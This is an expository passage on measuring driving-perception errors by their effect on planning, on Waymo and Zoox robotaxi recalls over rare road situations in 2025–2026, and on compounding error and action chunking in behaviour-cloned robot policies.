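Most differences in perception may not affect safety. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested a planner called PDM-Closed on 1,440 recorded moments, using the objects that a low-compute detector and a higher-compute one would have reported. The planner's safety score differed in only 45 moments (about 3 per cent). When the researchers removed detections that matched no recorded object, the number fell to 6, so most of the differences depended on these phantom objects. The researchers tested each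 moment separately, so they could not tell whether small differences would add up as the car drove on.

### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

Object detectors are usually scored by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. The score does not depend on what the car is about to do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that falsely detecting a car directly ahead lowers the score about as much as falsely detecting one 30 metres behind. The nuScenes Detection Score, named after a public driving dataset, combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and orientation, but it has much the same limitation.

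Philion and colleagues proposed a measure called planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. The network divides the area into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives each one a probability for several points in time over roughly the next four seconds. To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its predictions change:

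PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) · ln [Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)]

Here x is a square and t is a future time. P is the probability based on the true objects, and Q is based on the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two outcomes at a single future time. With the true objects, the network gives a 90 per cent probability of stopping before a crosswalk and 10 per cent of driving through. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the PKL is about 1.76. If it misses a car parked behind the vehicle and the probabilities change only to 89 and 11 per cent, the PKL is about 0.0005. Average precision could count each error as one missed object.

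When the researchers showed people scenes on which PKL and the standard scores disagreed, they agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. But PKL does not account for other road users reacting to the car during those few seconds. Its network is also only a rough model of driving, and the position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the real one. Because PKL measures how much a plan changes and not whether the change is dangerous, an error that makes a car stop needlessly can score as badly as one that makes it drive into someone.

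Other measures define the effect on planning differently. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) gives more weight to errors about road users to whom the planner is more sensitive. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how much an error changes the expected utility that the planner uses to compare its options. This can reveal an error that brings the car close to a different decision without changing its path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error, and does not require a complete planner.

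Planner-based measures may not always predict driving performance better than simpler ones. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in a complete simulated driving system. The nuScenes Detection Score tracked driving performance more closely than average precision did, but based on their results, they also warned against relying only on planner-based measures.

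Errors that matter for one planner may not matter for another. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) inserts hypothetical objects into a planner's input to find the regions of a scene where an object would change the planner's decision. When the researchers reused the regions they had found for a controller that brakes on a straight path on one that follows curves, precision fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects in the cameras' view. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7 per cent of the test events and a learned planner called Diffusion Planner in 56.8 per cent, so even a perfect detector would leave the learned planner with many failures. Engineers therefore need to repeat a planning-aware evaluation when they change the planner, even if the detector stays the same.

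End-to-end driving models are harder to evaluate in this way because they may have no object list to correct. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found that prediction error on recorded data correlated even less well with simulated driving performance than earlier studies had reported. A measure based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13 per cent.

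*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used simple linear models to read a driving network's predictions about other vehicles from its internal numbers. In near-collisions, the network responded to the critical vehicle too late. Replacing its wrong predictions with correct ones often produced a safer plan, which is good evidence that the errors affected the car's movement. But the network performed worse when the researchers removed surrounding vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. It had apparently learned to rely partly on vehicles that should not have mattered.

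## Why do rare situations still defeat robotaxis?

The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco both arose from situations the cars' engineers had not planned for. Recalls by robotaxi companies show that many more such situations still occur on city streets. In these recalls, a company formally notifies NHTSA that its fleet has a safety defect. The cars usually stay in service because the company can correct the defect with a software update. The table lists nine recalls from 2025 and 2026 by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Zoox, owned by Amazon.

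| Filed | Company | Situation | Vehicles | Reported events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Zoox | Car edging out of a driveway | 270 | 1 collision, no injuries |
| May 2025 | Waymo | Gates, chains and similar obstacles | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries |
| May 2025 | Zoox | Person lying beside the robotaxi | 270 | 1 collision, minor injuries |
| December 2025 | Waymo | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations, no collisions |
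| May 2026 | Waymo | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 empty car swept away, no injuries |
| June 2026 | Waymo | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries |
| July 2026 | Zoox | Heavy smoke | 105 | 1 event, no injuries |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions or injuries |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | 1 collision |

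### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few common situations, but a great many others each occur very rarely. Engineers call these the long tail because they form a long, low strip at the end of a graph that sorts situations from most to least frequent.

To record 100 examples of an event that occurs once per million kilometres, a fleet must drive 100 million kilometres on average. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week. At that pace, collecting the 100 examples would take about 31 weeks.

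The same driving also yields examples of every other equally common event, so a long list of such events need not lengthen the wait. But many events are far rarer. Suppose 5,000 kinds of event each occur once per 100 million kilometres on average. A fleet driving 3.2 million kilometres a week would encounter about 160 such events a week, but each particular kind only about once every 31 weeks. After a full year, nearly a fifth of the 5,000 kinds would still not have occurred. Recording 100 examples of each would take about 60 years, and fixing how the cars handle one kind would help in only one in 5,000 of these encounters.

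A larger fleet collects examples sooner, but it also runs into unfamiliar situations more often. A model that generalises helps more. If a model trained on lanes closed with cones also handles lanes closed by a parked truck, developers don't need 100 examples of each. Nobody can list every kind of situation in advance, because the number of kinds depends on which differences cause the model to make mistakes.

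Zoox recalled its cars over their handling of smoke after a single known incident. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under a remote worker's guidance. Zoox searched its records for similar events and found none.

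Emergency scenes seem less rare when the whole industry is considered. CNA's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* quotes a letter that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, sent to self-driving car companies that July. He wrote that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, and others of them failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones.

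### Closed lanes, from Phoenix to the California ban

Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes from April to November 2026, despite at least two rounds of repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the first months. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more cars did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

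Waymo gave two reasons, which may both have applied. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better recognition would fix only the first problem. In the second, the software could have recognised the cones and still steered between them because the planner rated the other hazard as more dangerous.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The software update addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

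Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report, counts 11 entries since 1 October. Eight had happened by 6 November, when Waymo narrowed its operating domain to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. At two million miles a week, 11 entries in 40 days is about one per million miles. Waymo's fleet had grown since NHTSA reported that mileage, so the overall rate was probably lower, but the rate per freeway mile must have been higher because much of the driving was on ordinary streets.

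California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the department cited two events. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break.

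Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris. This is difficult for a planner because software that does not recognise the manoeuvre will detect a slow vehicle with empty road ahead of it, and overtaking such a vehicle is normally sensible.

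Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, 26E086 for closed lanes and 26E087 for police hand signals. Each applies to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In late November the company was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes. California's ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

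### Detecting floodwater and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car met a flood on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept driving. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

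Thousands more pictures of flooded roads might not have prevented this, because the software had already detected the danger but responded to it poorly. It slowed the car instead of stopping it, and a car driven slowly into deep water can still lose control. Slowing down may have been a compromise, since a car that stops on a fast road can be hit from behind.

### Losing an officer's signal

In the case behind recall 26E087, the car recognised the situation and at first responded correctly. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection on 8 May 2026. The robotaxi stopped when one of them signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

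Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo's analysis found the software did not reliably retain an officer's signal while the officer was hidden. The company linked only this collision to the defect, and it finished updating the cars on 6 November. A human driver would assume that the order to stop still applied. Software needs an explicit or learned way to do the same, and a way to decide when an order has lapsed, because the officer may have left.

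Zoox found a related weakness in May 2025. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, though it did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to a loss of tracking that could occur when a person lay in certain positions next to a stationary or barely moving car. As at the Phoenix ramps, the software lacked a fact it needed. But an engineer who tested it on single images might find nothing wrong, because the failure occurs only when something that was visible disappears.

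### School buses and a fix that did not end the violations

Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on too early, even though school buses are common. The buses stop on the same streets every school day, and drivers must wait while a bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between two sensible aims in Waymo's software, which was designed to wait for school buses but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. The conflict may have existed for a long time without causing trouble before a change in another component triggered it.

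Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions. The August release may not explain every violation, because Atlanta's school district had counted six since May, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it that a fix was in place.

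One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. A remote worker in Michigan, prompted by the car to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) are preliminary, but they suggest that the software had stopped correctly and a person's mistake set the car moving again.

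In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, although that period includes the summer holidays.

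### The repair cycle

When a robotaxi fails in a new way, engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar events, a step called data mining. They rebuild the events in simulation, where they can vary speeds and positions to turn one incident into thousands of test cases. Then they retrain a model with the new examples, or change a hand-written rule, and rerun older test cases to check that the change broke nothing else. In the meantime, they can restrict the operating domain so that the cars avoid the situation.

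Zoox went through most of these steps in nine days in April 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect in how Zoox's robotaxis responded to a car that crept out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could predict too confidently that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path that left no time to avoid a collision.

After a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April, Zoox paused all driverless operations. By 10 April, it had found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so it resumed driverless operations on slower roads. Zoox identified the root cause the next day and began testing an update in simulation and on cars with human drivers. It released the update to the whole fleet on 16 and 17 April and then lifted the restriction.

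This worked quickly because Zoox could describe the dangerous situation precisely, including the speed. Closed lanes are harder to describe and to find in recordings. If the software does not recognise a closure, the recording may look like an ordinary freeway drive. Engineers then have to rely on other evidence, such as calls to remote workers, police reports or videos from the public.

Restricting the operating domain is faster than repairing the software, but it works only if the company can predict where the situation will arise. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. In May, it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company can't map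 a traffic break in advance the way it can map planned roadworks. Keeping cars off freeways requires no such prediction, but it also gives up every freeway trip that would have gone well.

### Was a learned model at fault?

Recall filings seldom show why rare situations defeat robotaxis. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floodwater and construction zones, and Zoox left it blank in its filing on smoke. Waymo mentioned a new prediction method when describing the school-bus defect, and Zoox blamed a wrong prediction in its filing on driveways, but neither company said whether a learned model made the predictions. The remedies don't show this either, because a "software update" may contain a retrained network, a new rule or both.

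The descriptions do allow some cautious guesses. A missed ramp sign or undetected smoke suggests a fault in perception, and so probably in a learned model. Driving into water that the car has detected suggests a fault in the planning code, which may be hand-written. Some recall descriptions are too vague to support a guess. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, which covers 332 Zoox vehicles, describes the defect as crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, which almost any part of the control pipeline could cause.

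### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo has a good overall crash record despite its recalls. The company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found the cars safer than human drivers.

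The record also seems to be improving. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road.

These figures are good evidence about crashes, but they leave out most of the events behind the recalls. The 11 autumn entries into closed lanes and the school-bus violations that led to citations didn't end in collisions, so they don't raise the crash rate. But a car that drives at speed through a construction zone may avoid hitting workers only because none are in its path.

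A low crash rate can also hide mistakes that few people would make. Waymo's recall over gates and chains followed 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). NHTSA had been investigating 22 incidents with the same generation of software. The agency said several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

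Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. Their drivers made separate mistakes, but a defect in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars until the company repairs it.

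## Why do small errors grow when a learned policy controls the robot?

The robotaxis in these recalls failed mostly because of something outside the car, such as a flood or a closed lane. A robot's own small mistakes can also lead it into an unfamiliar situation. Policies trained by behaviour cloning, which copies recorded demonstrations, are especially prone to this.

Suppose a household arm has learned to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the gripper always came down directly over it. The policy's first movement puts the gripper 2 millimetres too far to the left. The next camera image shows a position that few demonstrations contain, so the policy is less accurate there, and its next movement adds another 3 millimetres of error. The image after that is even more unusual. Eventually the gripper knocks the cup over, and no demonstration shows what to do with a cup lying on its side.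 Engineers call this compounding error, a covariate shift caused by the robot's own actions.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a policy to copy a person's steering in a racing game whose track floats in space. The kart kept falling off at about the same rate no matter how many laps they added to the training data. The person's laps were very similar, so they showed little about how to return to the middle of the track. In a second game, the policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them.

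### From 0.2 wrong steps to 40

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of an attempt, T is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encountered.

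At 20 actions a second, a ten-second task has T = 200 steps. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the expected number of wrong steps would be Tε = 0.2, or one in every five attempts, if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound allows up to T²ε = 40 expected wrong steps per attempt.

Suppose a policy gets the first step of a 200-step task wrong in 20 per cent of attempts but would make no mistakes in any of the demonstrator's later situations. Its average error rate over the demonstrator's situations is 0.001. But if a wrong first step leads to a state that no demonstration covers, and every later action is also wrong, then one attempt in five contains 200 wrong steps, which is an average of 40 per attempt. If the same error rate were spread evenly over the task, a robot that never recovers from a mistake would average about 19 wrong steps. A test on held-out demonstrations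 would give the same score in all these cases.

### When deviations shrink and when they grow

Robots rarely go from perfectly right to completely wrong in one step. A simple model tracks how far the robot has strayed from the demonstrated path:

next deviation = a × current deviation + new error

The factor a depends on the robot's physics and on how the policy responds to a deviation. If a is 1.05 and the policy makes no new errors, an initial deviation becomes about 130 times larger after 100 steps. The table shows what happens when the robot starts on the path and the policy adds an error of 1 millimetre at every step.

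| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 mm | 18 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 209 mm | 2,610 mm |

With a factor of 0.95, the deviation levels off at 20 millimetres, which is 20 times the error per step. At that point, each step removes 5 per cent of the deviation, or 1 millimetre, and the policy's error adds 1 millimetre back. With a factor of 1.05, the same policy error takes the robot 2.6 metres off course. After ten steps the three cases differ by only 5 millimetres, so a short test might not show which case applies to a given robot.

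Engineers call a system stable if deviations die away. An arm that follows position commands is usually stable without help from the policy, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling it towards the commanded position. A walking robot whose policy sets the motor torques directly may fall over if the policy stops correcting it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the low-level controller's gains, which set how strongly it corrects an error, affect the spread of a cloned policy's mistakes.

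### Exponential error in a stable system

A stable robot and a competent demonstrator may not be enough to prevent exponential growth. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that there are tasks in which the error during operation is at least proportional to

1.05ᴴ × error on the demonstrations

where H is the number of steps. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy's actions can change between neighbouring states.

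The proof makes several assumptions:

- Actions are continuous quantities, such as distances or torques.
- The robot's motion and the demonstrator's behaviour are smooth and contain no randomness.
- Deviations die away exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is.
- The training procedure has only the demonstrations. It has no model of the robot's physics and no chance to practise.
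- The learned policy is smooth and uses only the current state. It may add random noise, but the noise must not depend on the state.

The training method makes no difference under these assumptions. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and a reward without trying out actions.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Near the target, the demonstrations contain only forward offsets, so they never show how to correct a sideways one. A small error elsewhere in the task pushes the robot sideways. In one version of the construction, the next step would multiply an uncorrected sideways offset by 1.125 in the first system and by −0.969 in the second, where the robot swings to the other side. The demonstrator would cancel the offset completely in either system, but with corrections in opposite directions.

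The learned policy must use the same correction in both systems. If that correction is c times the offset, each step multiplies the offset by 1.125 + c in one system and by −0.969 + c in the other. These factors are always about 2.09 apart, so at least one has a magnitude of 1.047 or more. Whatever the value of c, the offset grows by at least 4.7 per cent a step in at least one of the systems.

The first system is stable without control despite its factor of 1.125 because a sideways offset also produces a forward one, which pushes the robot back towards the middle. The demonstrator's response to forward offsets happens to cancel this push, so a policy that copies the response removes this natural protection. In a simulation of such a system, random commands eventually kept the sideways offset smaller than any of the learned policies did. As training progressed, the learned policies' offset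 during operation increased, even though their error on held-out data fell.

If the robot is unstable without control, the error can double at every step. No policy trained only on the demonstrator's normal behaviour can avoid this in every such system, even a policy that is not smooth or that uses the whole history.

### Why discrete actions are easier

A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, avoids the worst of this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that even the T² growth can be avoided by using behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. The upper bound on the cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, a single policy covers all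 time steps, and the set of policies that training can choose from includes one that matches the demonstrator.

A policy that chooses from a list of buttons can match the demonstrator's choice exactly, and usually will, but a policy with continuous actions almost never does. If the demonstrator moves the gripper 12.30 millimetres and the policy moves it 12.31, the action is nearly perfect but still counts as different. The error rate ε is then close to 1, and Ross and Bagnell's bound for a 200-step task is 40,000 wrong steps, which is too high to be useful to an engineer.

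Some VLAs round each continuous action to one of a fixed set of values. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding errors like these can also compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the errors grow polynomially rather than exponentially if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

These exponential results describe the worst case, and errors grow more slowly on many tasks. Foster and colleagues also trained policies to imitate a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. When they made the walk longer, the policies' shortfall, as a share of the achievable reward, did not increase. Errors therefore won't necessarily grow exponentially, but they can even when the robot is stable and the policy has a low error on demonstrations.

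### Training on the robot's own mistakes

The most direct remedy is to collect training data in the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let the policy control the robot, record the states it reaches, and ask an expert what action they would have taken in each one. The engineers add these examples to the earlier data, train the policy again, and repeat.

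In the racing game, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of DAgger, and never fell off after 15. With an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, which also trained on states the policy itself reached but mixed several policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is about 5, and the bound in the earlier example falls from 40 wrong steps to about 1. If a single mistake ruins the task, as when the arm drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than T²ε.

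The method also needs an expert throughout training and a safe place for a poor policy to make mistakes. The first policies may reach states that a better one would never encounter, so Ross and colleagues allowed the expert to control part of each early attempt.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's corrections with a reward. The policy again trains in states it reaches itself, and it can learn recoveries that nobody demonstrated, because falling or dropping something lowers the reward. This requires a good reward and a great many attempts. The proof about stable systems does not apply once a policy can practise, but Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much practice helps when actions are continuous. The phone-packing fleet's policy failed much less often after training on the robots' own attempts, though the researchers did not measure how much of the improvement came from learning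 to recover from small errors.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Engineers can also disturb the robot while the expert is demonstrating. The recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations, without an unreliable policy having to control the robot. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, studied a method in which a computer adds random noise to each of the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations. The robot carries out the noisy action, but the computer records the action without the noise.

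If the computer recorded the noisy actions, the policy would learn to copy the noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the results were catastrophic at noise levels where recording the clean actions improved performance. The undisturbed half of the demonstrations is necessary because noise keeps the robot slightly off the ideal path, so a policy trained only on disturbed demonstrations might never learn what to do on the path itself.

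The noise doesn't have to push the robot equally far in every direction. The policy's mistakes and the noise both enter through the robot's commands, so noise moves the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most corrections in those directions, where they are most useful. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with this method, the error during operation grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. This holds even for robots that are unstable without control, as long as the expert can stabilise them and both the motion and the policies are smooth.

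In the experiments, policies imitated expert controllers for HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid over 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise improved performance about as much as two older methods, DAgger and DART. DART adjusts the noise to the policy's errors. Both older methods alternated between training and collecting new data over five rounds, whereas the simpler noise method collected all its data in one round. On the humanoid, the older methods did not always perform as well as the simpler one, partly because the early policies controlled the humanoid poorly.

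Too much noise makes a humanoid fall and ends the demonstration early, so the researchers set the humanoid's maximum noise level based on how much usable data remained. Random noise may also be unsuitable for a real robot doing delicate work with its fingers.

### Why action chunks can help

Outputting actions in chunks can stop errors from growing, even though the policy then responds less often to what the cameras show. If the robot is stable without control, deviations shrink while it carries out a chunk. A policy that responds at every step may overreact each time, before the previous deviation has died away.

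Suppose that each new plan enlarges the current deviation by half, and the robot's own stability then shrinks it by 5 per cent a step. If the policy replans at every step, the deviation grows by about 42 per cent a step (1.5 × 0.95 ≈ 1.42). If it instead carries out a chunk of eight steps before replanning, the deviation no longer grows, since 1.5 × 0.95⁸ is just under 1. If each plan tripled the deviation, chunks of 22 steps would be enough to stop the growth. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of such factors. The error during operation is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The proof requires that the policy would stabilise at least some simulated version of the robot, which ordinary training does not ensure.

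The first test of the idea used a simulated system like the one in the proof about stable systems. All the policies copied the demonstrations almost perfectly, but the error grew exponentially when they replanned often and stayed under control when they used longer chunks of actions.

The second test was Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm. The demonstrations came from another policy that used only the current state, and the learned policies received the complete state, so neither human memory nor hidden objects could explain the results. Policies that carried out several actions before replanning succeeded far more often than policies that predicted the same number of actions but replanned after each one. Success fell again when the chunks became too long.

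Executing actions in chunks made HalfCheetah perform much worse. It has no low-level controller to keep it stable during a chunk, so its deviations can grow until the policy plans again. The arm in Tool Hang follows position commands, so it does have such a controller. Chunks can also work badly when demonstrations are noisy, because the policy must predict a long sequence of corrections to disturbances that have not happened yet.

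### Other explanations for chunks

Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit of action chunking on ordinary tasks comes from limiting compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunks mainly make up for a policy's short memory. A person demonstrating a task may pause for a second before grasping an object, while the image hardly changes. A policy that uses only the last one or two images can't tell how long it has been waiting, so the robot may stay still. A chunk that includes the end of the pause gets it moving again.

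Zeng and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstrator on four simulated tasks. When the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state, policies generally did best by replanning at every step. On a furniture assembly task, changing the demonstrator affected the best chunk length (the number of actions executed before replanning) much more than measures to reduce compounding error, including a variant of DAgger, did.

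This conflicts with the Tool Hang result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's team may have used too few demonstrations, which would exaggerate compounding error. Zeng's team used at least 200, compared with 50 or 100 for Tool Hang. They also note that the Tool Hang demonstrator succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. Keeping only its successful attempts could have made its behaviour seem to depend on more than the current state.

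In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both explanations. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, the image from ten steps earlier was the best predictor of a person's action, probably because people react with a delay. Policies that chose a single action at each step from an old image did at least as well as policies that used chunks. Acting on older images also reduced compounding error. Chunks had a further benefit in some settings, because a policy that learns to predict from many different delays behaves like a group of models, which is more robust than a single model.

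Stability may also vary during a task. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to an action at many points and measured whether the error grew. Neither finishing the chunk nor replanning consistently made the error shrink, and replanning rarely reversed the growth. An engineer therefore can't rely on a fixed chunk length to control errors throughout a task, even on a robot that is stable most of the time.

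### What a long chunk costs

The longer the chunk, the later the robot responds to anything unexpected. At 20 actions a second, a 32-step chunk takes 1.6 seconds. If a person reaches into the workspace at a random moment, an average of 0.8 seconds will pass before the policy uses an image that shows the hand. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 80 centimetres in that time. Any time spent computing the next chunk adds to the delay.

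As *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) notes, later actions in a chunk also rely on an increasingly outdated image, so small errors can make them fail even when nobody disturbs the robot. According to *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), tasks with noisy sensors or uncertain motion need shorter chunks. One example is fitting a peg into a hole, where a slight misalignment can jam the peg and the robot must respond to the contact.

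One compromise is to vary the chunk length. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates how many actions to carry out. It bases this estimate on the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly the model uses each part of its input. In a demonstration on a real robot, the chunks became shorter when the gripper grasped or placed a cube.

Engineers can measure how the timing of an unexpected change affects a robot's success. The *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) benchmark makes the same change to a scene either before the robot starts an instruction or while the robot is carrying it out. The earlier instructions and the robot's movements up to that point are identical, so any difference in success comes from the timing.

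A longer memory might remove the need to compromise between long action chunks and frequent replanning. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies enough past images, long chunks no longer helped, and the policies that replanned at every step performed best. Most current policies still use only one or two images, partly because a longer history gives them more misleading patterns to learn.

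## What do policies learn from demonstrations instead of the task?

A cloned policy that does well on held-out demonstrations can still fail on the robot, either because its errors grow or because it may have learned the wrong cue. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an arm that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands to the left of the cup. "Go to the cup" and "go to the right of the bowl" fit these recordings equally well, but if the arm has learned the second rule, it fails when someone moves the bowl.

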